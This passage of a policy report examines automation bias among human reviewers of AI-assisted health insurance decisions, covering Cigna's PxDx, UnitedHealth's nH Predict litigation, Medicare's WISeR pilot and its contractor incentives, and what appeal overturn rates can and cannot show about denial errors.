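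These effects were modest. Each measure of outside information moved the officers' contribution by 3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation, and each measure of targets, personal ties or weak supervision moved it by 9.7% to 16.2%. The study covers only approved loans, so it cannot show how many good applicants the officers refused. The results suggest that incentives can matter at least as much as information, and clinical training would not fix a problem with incentives.

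Follow-up interviews in the Joint Research Centre study support this. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. An insurer's reviewer may face the same conflict whenever an approval costs the company money.

### What carries over to health insurance

Very little data comes from utilization review itself. Becker's Payer Issues reports in *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* that insurers have not shared how long their reviewers spend on files they deny. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says many insurers do not document their models' accuracy. An insurer that knows neither p nor d cannot calculate whether its reviews help.

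Some differences between these experiments and insurance review suggest that the experiments understate the problem. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study had no reason to prefer a wrong answer, while an insurer saves money on a wrong denial. The Chinese loan officers spoke to every applicant, but a utilization reviewer may see only documents. The review times reported at Cigna are also far shorter than any in the experiments.

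Other differences suggest the opposite. Experimenters often plant many errors, such as 12 in 40 mammograms. Participants also know that no real patient will suffer, so doctors may be more careful at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by physicians who did not. The physicians therefore probably did not copy the chatbot's text wholesale, but the result does not show that they caught its mistakes.

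It is reasonable to expect that a wrong recommendation can mislead qualified people in other settings too. The exact percentages should not be applied to those settings, because the figures for the mammography readers and the pathologists already differ so much.

### Which remedies work

In an independent first reading, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the machine's. This prevents the recommendation from anchoring the first judgment, but the reviewer may still change it later. In both the dermatology and the pathology experiments, experts decided first and some still gave up correct answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, participants improved whether they saw the recommendation before or after making their own judgment. The strongest argument for a first reading is that it records every case in which the software changed the reviewer's mind, and a second person could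 check those cases before a denial goes out. Because a first reading takes longer, a plan might reserve it for requests that its referral rule marks as difficult.

Showing reviewers the source evidence has had mixed results. Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped Lu's loan evaluators, but among the dermatologists, citations that looked supportive were associated with worse resistance to errors. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Evidence seems to help most when it lets the reviewer notice a contradiction. The screen used to review a denial could therefore show the passages that favor approval next to those that favor refusal. Nobody appears to have tested this on insurance reviewers, but it would at least stop the software from showing only the evidence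 for its own recommendation.

Targeted warnings have better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases, half of them with seriously wrong advice from ChatGPT. One group also saw the tool's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so the traffic light may not account for the whole gain. The traffic light would fail if the other models made the same mistake as the first, for instance because they all read a file with a missing page.

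Writing down reasons takes little effort, but the evidence that it improves decisions is indirect. Every loan officer in Chen and colleagues' study had to give written reasons, so there was no comparison group. Officers who recorded more outside information added more value, but perhaps because they had asked better questions and not because of the writing itself. A plan that requires reasons only for overrides also makes it easier to agree with the software than to disagree. The plan should require reasons for denials too, and have the reviewer name a fact from the file that was not in the software's summary, because otherwise a language model could write the reasons.

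A health plan could measure the catch rate directly by planting wrong denials among the real ones. Specialists would agree on the correct answers beforehand, and the plan would intercept the planted denials before any patient received a letter. If reviewers caught 20 of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. The plan would also have to plant correct denials, or reviewers could score perfectly by reversing every denial. Regular testing would plausibly make reviewers more careful, since a reviewer who expects a test has a reason to keep checking even when the software is usually right. Experiments like the mammography study do not show this, because they use planted errors to measure reliance.

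The reasoning behind caseload limits is the most obvious, but none of these studies tested them directly. Time pressure did not change how often the pathologists gave in to wrong advice, but it made their resulting errors larger. The lender's officers added less value at busy times. When the lender began to judge them explicitly on loan quality as well as quantity, they made better use of outside information and targets distorted their decisions less, but the effects of fatigue became worse. A health plan could test a limit by giving a random half of its reviewers fewer cases for a month and comparing how many planted errors each half caught.

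## How clinician sign-off worked at Cigna, UnitedHealth and Medicare's WISeR pilot

Insurers seldom disclose how their reviewers work, but some details about two large insurers and one Medicare program have emerged through news reports, court cases and public-records requests. Cigna used software to select claims for its doctors to deny. UnitedHealth used a model to predict how long patients would need nursing care. WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a pilot in six states in which Medicare pays technology companies to review treatment requests and requires a clinician to confirm each denial.

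The account of Cigna comes from a news investigation. Much of the case against UnitedHealth consists of allegations the court has not yet ruled on. The evidence on WISeR includes contracts and status reports from government files.

| | Cigna's PxDx | UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Medicare's WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's task | Find claims where the test does not fit the diagnosis | Forecast how long a patient will need nursing care | Help compare requests with Medicare's coverage criteria |
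| Clinician's task | Sign the denials | Decide on coverage, according to the company | Confirm each refusal |
| Who gains from a denial | Cigna, or the employer whose plan it runs | UnitedHealth | The contractor, which earns a share of the avoided spending |
| Reply to critics | Simple sorting speeds up payment | The tool does not decide coverage | Clinicians, audits and appeals prevent wrong denials |

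### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023, ProPublica described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could deny many such claims at once. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied about 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

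At that rate, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. One doctor working full time could finish them in two and a half weeks. If the doctors had spent two minutes reading each file, they could have read 3,000 files in those 100 hours, or 1% of the total. Spending five minutes on every claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about two months' work for 75 doctors.

The average is strong evidence that doctors did not read most of the files, but it does not show how many denials were wrong. A mismatch may mean the test is useless for the patient's condition, in which case a careful doctor would refuse the claim too. Or the clinic may have entered the wrong code, or the patient may have had a second illness that appeared only in the notes. A doctor would have to open the file to know which explanation was correct.

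Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software and not AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster for routine claims, and that it did not stop anyone from receiving care because it ran after treatment. The last point is fair, but a patient can be left with the bill if the insurer will not pay for a test. Short reviews also reduced the time Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, and Cigna kept the money when it denied claims on policies it insured itself.

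Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the judge did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had failed to review the insurance claims.

### The government's case against UMR

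The US Department of Labor made a similar complaint in 2023 about UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that administers employers' self-funded plans. The department alleged that UMR had refused emergency-room claims based only on diagnosis codes, and for several years had refused claims for urine drug tests without checking whether each patient needed one. KFF reported that UMR settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

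The Cigna and UMR cases both concern bulk denials, but Cigna could point to a doctor's signature on each of its denials. The Labor Department alleged that UMR had not judged medical necessity case by case at all, which is easier to prove than a careless review. The department also did not need a new AI law, because ERISA's duty of full and fair review already applied. Federal enforcement may be the main protection for members of self-funded plans, which state AI laws probably do not cover.

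### UnitedHealth's forecasts of nursing care

The lawsuit over Carol Clemens's care concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired. The program compares a patient with earlier patients to forecast how long she will need post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. For example, it might forecast that an 80-year-old with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing facility. Her family could use that forecast to prepare for her return home, but the insurer could also use it to decide when to stop paying.

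UnitedHealth denies the plaintiffs' claim that this software replaced doctors, and calls the idea that it makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise." The company says the forecast helps staff and families plan care, while physicians decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria. Both accounts could describe the same process, since a physician might have the final say on every case and still nearly always choose the forecast date.

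*Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These figures do not show that nH Predict caused the rise. The year 2020 is also a poor baseline, because many insurers relaxed their authorization rules when the pandemic began.

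The figures also combine several kinds of facility. UnitedHealth told the court in a declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities, where naviHealth does use it, is therefore more relevant. The Senate staff found that this rate was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. But UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, and any of these could have contributed to the increase.

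### What the court has and has not decided

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's most detailed recent account of the UnitedHealth case is its March 2026 order, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). Judge John Tunheim had ruled earlier that federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but he let them pursue claims for breach of contract and of the implied contractual duty of good faith. These claims survived because they depend on UnitedHealth's own coverage documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

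The plaintiffs must therefore prove that UnitedHealth broke this promise. A doctor's signature on each denial would help the company but might not be enough. If the evidence showed that doctors signed whatever the forecast suggested, the court would have to decide whether they had really made the decisions. European courts face a similar question when a company claims that its decisions are not "solely" automated.

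UnitedHealth wanted to start with evidence about only the named plaintiffs and then ask for judgment. The court refused because the plaintiffs want to represent a class of patients. In its March 2026 order, the court decided what UnitedHealth must hand over before trial.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | It need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Documents on how it works, its goals and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
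| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care | The companies' overall revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who recommend post-acute care | Disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee |
| Oversight | Records of its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

The staff records may be the most revealing, because they could show whether UnitedHealth marked employees down when their patients stayed longer than forecast. If it did, its doctors had less freedom to disagree than the coverage documents implied; otherwise, its account becomes more believable. Many of the documents must go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare how its staff worked before and after.

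But without the data and source code, the plaintiffs will find it hard to test whether the forecasts were accurate. They may learn that doctors followed nH Predict closely, but not how often this was a mistake. The court also left the central dispute, whether UnitedHealth used the program to make coverage decisions, for a later stage. It said the Senate report had "confirmed" a doubling of denials when explaining why older documents were relevant, but it did not find that the program caused wrongful denials.

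### How a request moves through WISeR

Prior authorization was rare in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organization, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, almost two per enrollee, while traditional Medicare made about one for every 50 people it covered. WISeR extends the practice to services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal steroid injections, skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. It began in January 2026 and is due to run through 2031.

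WEDI (2025), a health technology industry group, lists one contractor for each of the pilot's six states: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. CMS, the Medicare agency, describes the procedure in the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), which it wrote for these companies.

A clinic in Oklahoma that wants to give a patient a spinal injection can send the request to Humata directly or through the contractor that processes Medicare claims in the region. Humata first checks the patient's identity, the clinic's eligibility and whether WISeR covers the service. If something is missing or the service is out of scope, it dismisses the request without considering medical necessity.

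Otherwise Humata's software and clinicians compare the medical records with Medicare's coverage criteria. The company can approve the request or refuse it, which CMS calls a provisional affirmation or a non-affirmation. Before the company refuses a request, one of its clinicians must review it and confirm that it does not meet the criteria. The clinic should have an answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.

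After a refusal, the clinic can resubmit the request as often as it likes and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition. CMS guarantees that expertise only for the conversation. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires an "appropriately licensed" reviewer for the original refusal, so the clinic may have to ask for the conversation before a specialist considers the case. The clinic can also give the injection without approval and bill Medicare, which will refuse the claim. The clinic or patient can then appeal.

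A clinic can treat a patient without prior authorization, but Medicare then holds the claim while the contractor asks for the records. CMS requires a clinician to review each of these claims as well.

The clinician's job is to "confirm" a refusal, which suggests that she sees the software's conclusion before reaching her own. The guide neither requires nor rules out this order. It sets a deadline for the contractor's answer but no minimum time for the clinician's review. A contractor could therefore follow the written procedure with either a careful reading or a quick signature, and automation bias makes the quick signature especially risky.

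An engineer quoted by Think Global Health claims that in practice CMS employees make the final decisions and that the contractors' technology plays little or no part. This account contradicts CMS's published procedure. When the outlet asked the contractors about denials, Humata's chief executive said that CMS tracked the overall figures and could better discuss them.

### What a contractor earns from a refusal

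Published figures for the contractors' share of the savings differ. In the guide, which CMS revised in December 2025 to match an amendment to the contractors' agreements, the rate is 25%. The contractor does not receive a quarter of the full price, however, because CMS adjusts the amount:

payment = average spending × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average is what Medicare recently spent in the state on a visit that included the service. The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, because the contractor should not be paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier depends on a score for measures such as accuracy and speed.

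| Quality score | Share of payment the contractor keeps |
|---:|---:|
| 85–100% | 100% |
| 60–84% | 95% |
| Below 60% | 90% |

If a visit costs Medicare $2,000 on average and the discount is 5%, a contractor with a high quality score earns $2,000 × 0.95 × 0.25 = $475 for a refusal that stands, and nothing for an approval. With the worst possible score it still earns $427.50, and it could make up the difference by issuing about 11% more refusals.

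CMS argues that other features discourage wrong refusals. The contractor gets no payment if the clinic resubmits successfully, and it must return its payment if a later appeal succeeds. It can earn only one payment per patient for a service, and it pays for reviewing every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the program.

These rules reduce the incentive, but their effect depends heavily on clinics' persistence. Suppose the company refuses a request that deserves approval, even after a clinician has reviewed it. If the clinic resubmits and wins, the company loses its $475 and pays for another review, whose cost is assumed here to be $60. If the clinic gives up, the company keeps the $475. On these figures, the wrong refusal is profitable unless about 89% of clinics resubmit, ignoring the risk that an audit catches it.

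CMS pays the company rather than the clinician, so the incentive affects a review only through the caseloads, targets or pay that the company sets. Medicaid's rules are stricter and forbid private plans from paying reviewers in a way that rewards denying necessary care. Medicare could remove most of the conflict in WISeR by paying the same fee for every correct decision, whether approval or denial.

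### Refusals and delays in the first months

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its WISeR records in March 2026 and released about 1,000 pages that September. Writing for EFF, Cohen (2026) reports in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix, in Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

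Innovaccer's figures for Ohio look very different. Its slides in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* report 45,000 cases since May 2026, with about 22% dismissed, 15% waiting for medical records and an approval rate of about 80%. The approval rate presumably covers only the requests Innovaccer had decided, since the dismissed and waiting cases make up about 37% of the total.

A patient's chance of approval may therefore depend on which company reviews the request, but these figures are not enough to tell. They cover different months, and clinics in Washington may have sent in poorer records while they were learning the new system. A contractor can also refuse a request because of a technical error. To compare the companies fairly, CMS could give each the same sample of files and have independent specialists determine the correct decisions.

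The evidence of delay is clearer. CMS tells the public that contractors should answer within 72 hours, but in January many requests took longer, and one went unanswered for 83 days. Providers told CMS that patients were in pain while they waited. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma, had for years driven two and a half hours each way for a quarterly spinal injection. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that in February he arrived to find he now needed approval, and had to make the five-hour round trip twice to get one injection.

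Opponents of the program have collected similar reports. The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office describes longer waits, using hospital association data from 16 Washington hospitals. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* cites a Seattle Times interview with a patient who needed more than two months to reverse a wrong denial. Neither source is neutral, because hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure and the newsletter campaigns against insurers. But CMS's records support the complaints about delay.

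CMS wrote to four of the six contractors, asking for information or a plan to correct their performance, according to EFF. The letters concerned late responses, technical failures and poor communication with providers, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that CMS required a corrective plan from Virtix because it had missed the 72-hour limit.

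The letters are evidence that CMS watches its contractors. But lateness is much easier to detect than a wrong refusal, and pressure to answer faster can make the review worse. A contractor with too few clinicians could meet the deadline by hiring more, approving more requests automatically or spending less time reviewing each refusal. Only spending less time would preserve its income from refusals without raising its costs.

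About a month before the launch, Innovaccer's software was not ready and CMS would not postpone the start, so the company told CMS it would approve every request until it had a working system. Medicare lost some savings, but patients in Ohio were spared refusals from untested software. The case also shows that a contractor can avoid delaying care during a technical failure if CMS lets it approve requests by default.

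EFF had also asked for any tests of the software's accuracy, bias or tendency to invent facts, and says that important questions about these systems remain unanswered. Its account of the records doesn't include how often clinicians overrode the software or how long they spent on a refusal. Those figures would be better evidence of the clinicians' role than the number of refusals.

### What the fall in treatment means

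Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first large study of WISeR's effects in the medical journal JAMA on October 26, 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), they used a database of more than 310 million patient records to count visits at which traditional Medicare patients received services that now need authorization. They compared the counts in the six WISeR states with those in the other 44 states and the District of Columbia, in the two years before the launch and the six months after it.

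The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison states from the change in the WISeR states, which removes trends that affect the whole country equally. For example, if injections fell by 17% in the WISeR states and 2% in the comparison states, the estimated effect would be a drop of about 15%.

| Service | Change in monthly visits | Relative to baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
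| Spinal (epidural) steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| Other WISeR services | −56.3 | −19.5% |

Working back from the percentages gives baselines of about 730 and 290 visits a month, so the combined decline is roughly 16%. TechTarget reports that the researchers found no significant change in services that did not need authorization, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the declines. According to the Congressional Research Service, CMS chose the states so that evaluators could compare them with other states in the same claims-processing regions.

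Some doubt remains because a national change can affect some states more than others. *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (National Law Review, 2026) mentions other Medicare payment changes that were already reducing spending. If clinics in the WISeR states had relied more on the affected services, the study would attribute part of that reduction to WISeR. Innovaccer's automatic approvals, by contrast, probably weakened the program's early effect in Ohio.

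Even if WISeR caused the whole fall, the study cannot show whether patients needed the missing care. The database includes only treatments that patients received, so the researchers could not examine why an injection did not happen. The contractor may have refused it, correctly or wrongly. The clinic may have decided the paperwork was not worth the trouble, or the patient may have been waiting for an answer when the study ended in June. HealthDay reports that Neprash called this the key question and said the researchers could not yet answer it.

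To answer this question, researchers would need the medical records of people who went without treatment, including those whose clinics never sent a request. Specialists could judge a sample of these cases without knowing the contractor's decision. Researchers could also follow the patients to see whether their pain worsened, they turned to stronger drugs or they had the procedure later. A fall in injections with no change in patients' health would support CMS's view that many were wasteful.

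The study also does not separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization. AcademyHealth concludes that prior authorization reliably reduces use of the services it targets, so Medicare might have seen a similar fall with human reviewers and no AI. Mathematica, a research company, has a contract worth up to $12 million to evaluate whether WISeR cuts spending without reducing quality, according to the contracts database HigherGov. The contract lasts a little over seven years.

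### Attempts in Congress to stop the pilot

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, classified WISeR as a rule that Congress could overturn (Becker's Hospital Review, *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Democrats introduced resolutions to do so in both chambers. On July 16, the Senate voted along party lines against ending the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*), by 50 to 46 (Common Dreams, *'Their Goal Is to Destroy Medicare'*).

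The attempt to defund WISeR had more support from Republicans. On June 9 the House Appropriations Committee adopted, by voice vote, an amendment that would bar CMS from spending federal funds on WISeR or similar programs in traditional Medicare. The ban would take effect only if it became part of a spending law. In November TechTarget reported that efforts to defund WISeR were continuing and that CMS still planned to add more services.

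A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists candidates including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. In it, CMS acknowledged that some of these would need urgent or emergency authorization. Even the two-day deadline for urgent requests would be far too long for a patient waiting for an air ambulance.

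## How a first appeal is decided and what overturn rates show

A patient whose health plan denies care can ask the plan to reconsider. Someone other than the original reviewer then considers the case, often with evidence the original reviewer didn't have. Most of these appeals succeed in Medicare Advantage, but that is weak evidence that most denials are wrong, because patients appeal only a small share of denials.

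### One appeal, from notice to result

A child's health plan refused five days of hospital monitoring for seizures and proposed monitoring at home. If the family's coverage comes from a parent's job, the appeal follows the federal claims procedure for employer plans in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

The denial notice must give the specific reason for the denial and the plan provision it is based on. It must also state what further information the family could supply, why the plan needs it and how to appeal. If the plan relied on an internal guideline, the notice must include the guideline or offer a free copy.

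The family has at least 180 days to appeal. They can ask for free copies of all documents relevant to the claim and find out which medical experts the plan consulted, even if it ignored their advice. It helps to request the file early, because it shows what the first reviewer had. If the hospital's notes on the child's breathing are missing, the parents will know to send them. It also helps to ask for any machine-written summary, since the reviewer may have read nothing else.

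The child's neurologist might also phone the plan's doctor, which insurers call a peer-to-peer conversation. The claims procedure does not require this call, but it can settle the matter in minutes if the reviewer overlooked a fact. If the plan changes its decision after the call, it may not count this as an appeal, in which case the appeal statistics would omit the correction.

If the call fails, the parents can add records, letters and comments to their written appeal. The plan must consider all of it, whether or not the first reviewer saw it. The person who decides the appeal may not defer to the original decision, and may not be the person who made it or that person's subordinate. When a denial involves medical judgment, the decision-maker must consult a health professional who has training and experience in the relevant field and who neither advised on the denial nor is a subordinate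 of someone who did. The orthopedic surgeon who approved the draft denial would meet neither requirement.

These rules make the second reviewer independent of the first, but not of the software. If the machine-written summary left out the child's breathing problems, a new neurologist who reads only that summary will miss them too.

If the plan upholds the denial, it must again explain its reasons in writing and tell the family about their right to sue. It can require no more than two appeals before a lawsuit, and it cannot charge for them. If it doesn't follow proper procedure, the family can go to court without finishing the appeals.

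### Deadlines and second reviewers

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires insurers that sell policies under the Affordable Care Act to follow the employer-plan procedure with some additions. For example, they must treat a retroactive cancellation of coverage as a denial, so the customer can appeal it. Medicare Advantage has its own rules, including the 30-day limit in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Timeframes and responsibility for reconsiderations*.

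| | Employer plans | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent appeal | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Other appeal before treatment | 30 days, or 15 for each of two appeals | 30 days |
| Who decides | A plan fiduciary, who has a legal duty to members, with no part in the denial | Someone with no part in the denial |
| Expertise for medical denials | The fiduciary must consult a professional trained in the relevant field | A physician with expertise in the relevant field must decide |
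| If the plan upholds the denial | The patient must take the next step | The case goes automatically to independent review |

The Medicare rule gives the specialist more power than the rule for employer plans, where the specialist only advises and a fiduciary without medical training could still deny the appeal. Medicare Advantage also has stricter requirements for who reviews a first appeal than for who does the initial review, where the reviewer does not have to be a physician.

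When employer plans cut short a course of treatment they have already approved, they must also warn the patient early enough for an appeal to finish before coverage ends. Medicare has a separate process for decisions to end nursing facility care, such as Carol Clemens's. Her insurer took only a day to refuse her appeal, so speed alone would not have helped her.

### Reasons that a patient can contest

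Suppose a nursing facility patient receives a notice that reads, "further care is not medically necessary under our guidelines." She can disagree, but she cannot tell what the plan got wrong. A more useful notice would state that the plan covers nursing care until a patient can walk 50 feet without help, and cite a therapist's note of December 27 recording that she did. She could then check whether the note is about her and whether the therapist wrote "with help".

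If software influenced the decision, the notice should also disclose what the software contributed, such as a forecast that she would need 14 days. A Medicare Advantage plan may not end coverage because of a forecast alone, so this disclosure could reveal a violation. The rules for employer plans require the notice to give the reason and the guideline but do not specifically mention software. For disability benefits, the same rules require the plan to explain why it disagreed with the claimant's own doctors. They do not list this requirement for health plans, though such an explanation would help this patient too.

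*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that an organization revoke its decision. It distinguishes this from recourse, which helps a person get a better result next time, and from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Telling a refused borrower how much more she needed to earn gives her recourse, but not enough information to demand that the lender revoke its refusal.

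Huang and Grote think such explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. The nursing patient could enter that she lives alone and see whether the program's forecast changes. If the forecast stayed at 14 days, she would have reason to suspect that the program did not use her home circumstances, and she could ask the reviewer to consider them.

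Evidence that justifies another review may not be enough to reverse the denial. If the first reviewer spent 90 seconds on the case, someone should look again, but a careful reviewer might reach the same conclusion. Evidence that the software is wrong in 30% of similar cases also justifies another review, but this case may be among the 70% it gets right. To win, the patient needs evidence about her own condition, such as a note showing that she cannot stand without help.

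Patients in American health plans can file a first appeal without any evidence of error, so evidence about the software matters less to them than their own records and the criterion the plan says they didn't meet. That evidence is more useful to regulators, who can use it to reopen thousands of cases at once, and to people who have a right to human review only if they can show that a machine made the decision.

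### What insurers have reported

The newest figures that include both the number of denials and the share appealed are for 2024. That year, Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of these denials, or about 470,000, and the plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. The other 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

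Since March 2026, federal rules have required many insurers to publish prior authorization figures on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first year's data, for 2025, from 14 large insurers. Insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of requests or appeals, and the figures exclude prescription drugs.

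KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) provides a third set of figures, which covers bills for care that patients had already received. The plans it covers are sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of about 85 million denied in-network claims, or roughly three in a thousand. Insurers upheld 165,863 of the appealed denials. KFF reports the upheld share as 66%, but these counts work out to 63% upheld and 37% overturned.

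| Decisions | Total | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 52.8 million | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage standard requests, 2025 | Not required | 12% | Not required | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care standard requests, 2025 | Not required | 14% | Not required | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov standard requests, 2025 | Not required | 18% | Not required | 43% |
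| HealthCare.gov in-network claims, 2024 | 451 million | 19% | 0.3% | 37% |

The Medicare Advantage overturn rates of 80.7% and 67% are not directly comparable, so the rate may not have fallen. The 67% figure, for 2025, leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and some insurers may have included independent reviews in it. KFF also weighted each company's percentage by its enrollment instead of its number of requests.

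The weighting can change the result considerably. Two insurers might each have a million members, with one denying 4% of its 3 million requests and the other denying 13% of its 1 million. Together they deny about 6% of requests, but the average of their denial rates weighted by membership is 8.5%. Real insurers differ similarly. In 2024, Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and denied 4.2% of them, while UnitedHealth received 1.0 per member and denied 12.8%.

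HealthCare.gov claims involve a different kind of dispute. Only 5% of the reasons that insurers gave for in-network denials concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative and 36% were "other". Some errors, such as a wrong billing code, can be corrected without a doctor. KFF does not count a claim as denied if the provider resubmitted it and the insurer then paid, so many corrected errors are missing from its figures.

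A rule CMS proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish counts as well as percentages, including how many requests remain denied after an appeal. It would still not require them to break the figures down by type of service.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a Medicare Advantage plan issues 1,000 denials and matches the 2024 averages. Patients appeal 115 of them. The plan reverses 93 and upholds 22, and nobody re-examines the other 885.

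Assume for now that every reversal corrected an error and that every upheld denial was right. If all 885 unappealed denials were also right, 93 of the 1,000 were wrong, or 9.3%. If all 885 were wrong, the total would be 978, or 97.8%. The true share could be anywhere between these two figures. In general, if *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal and *o* is the share of appeals that succeed, the error rate lies between

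*a* × *o* and *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*).

The width of this range is 1 − *a*, so only more appeals can narrow it. A higher overturn rate moves the whole range upward.

Both assumptions are also doubtful. A plan may reverse a denial because the doctor's office sent a missing test result. If new documents explain 40% of the reversals, the first reviewers were wrong on the evidence they had in 56 of the 93 cases. Their possible error rate then ranges from 5.6% to 94.1%. If every reversal depended on new documents, the lower limit would be zero. The second reviewers may also have made mistakes, so some of the 22 upheld denials may have been wrong. Without these assumptions, the appeal figures are compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100%.

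Some denials are reversed because the plan receives new documents, such as a test result. A measure of harm to patients should count these reversals when the patient qualified all along, because she still went without care while the plan lacked the result. A measure of reviewers' competence should exclude them unless the reviewer should have asked for the documents.

A plan could get a much better estimate by having specialists recheck a random sample of the unappealed denials. If they found errors in 40 of 200, the estimate for all 885 would be 177 errors. Adding the 93 reversals would bring the total to 270, or 27%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The 200 reviews would have narrowed the range from 88 points to about ten, though the estimate still treats every reversal as the correction of an error.

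### When nearly every appeal succeeds

The US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, examined requests for care after a hospital stay in June 2024. The review covered 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that these insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

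Half of the requests went through naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary in the lawsuit over Clemens's care. Insurers reversed 97% of its nursing facility denials on appeal. The rate was 99.7% for UnitedHealth's own plans, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* from Becker's Payer Issues. These figures cover decisions about admission, not length of stay, so they are not a test of nH Predict. NaviHealth also denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% for long-term care hospitals. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for either, so high denial rates evidently do not require that software.

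Appeals succeed much less often for those more intensive kinds of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives overturn rates of 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. The table applies the same bounds to each setting, again on the assumption that the appeal decisions were right.

| Denied care | Appealed | Overturned | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
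|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
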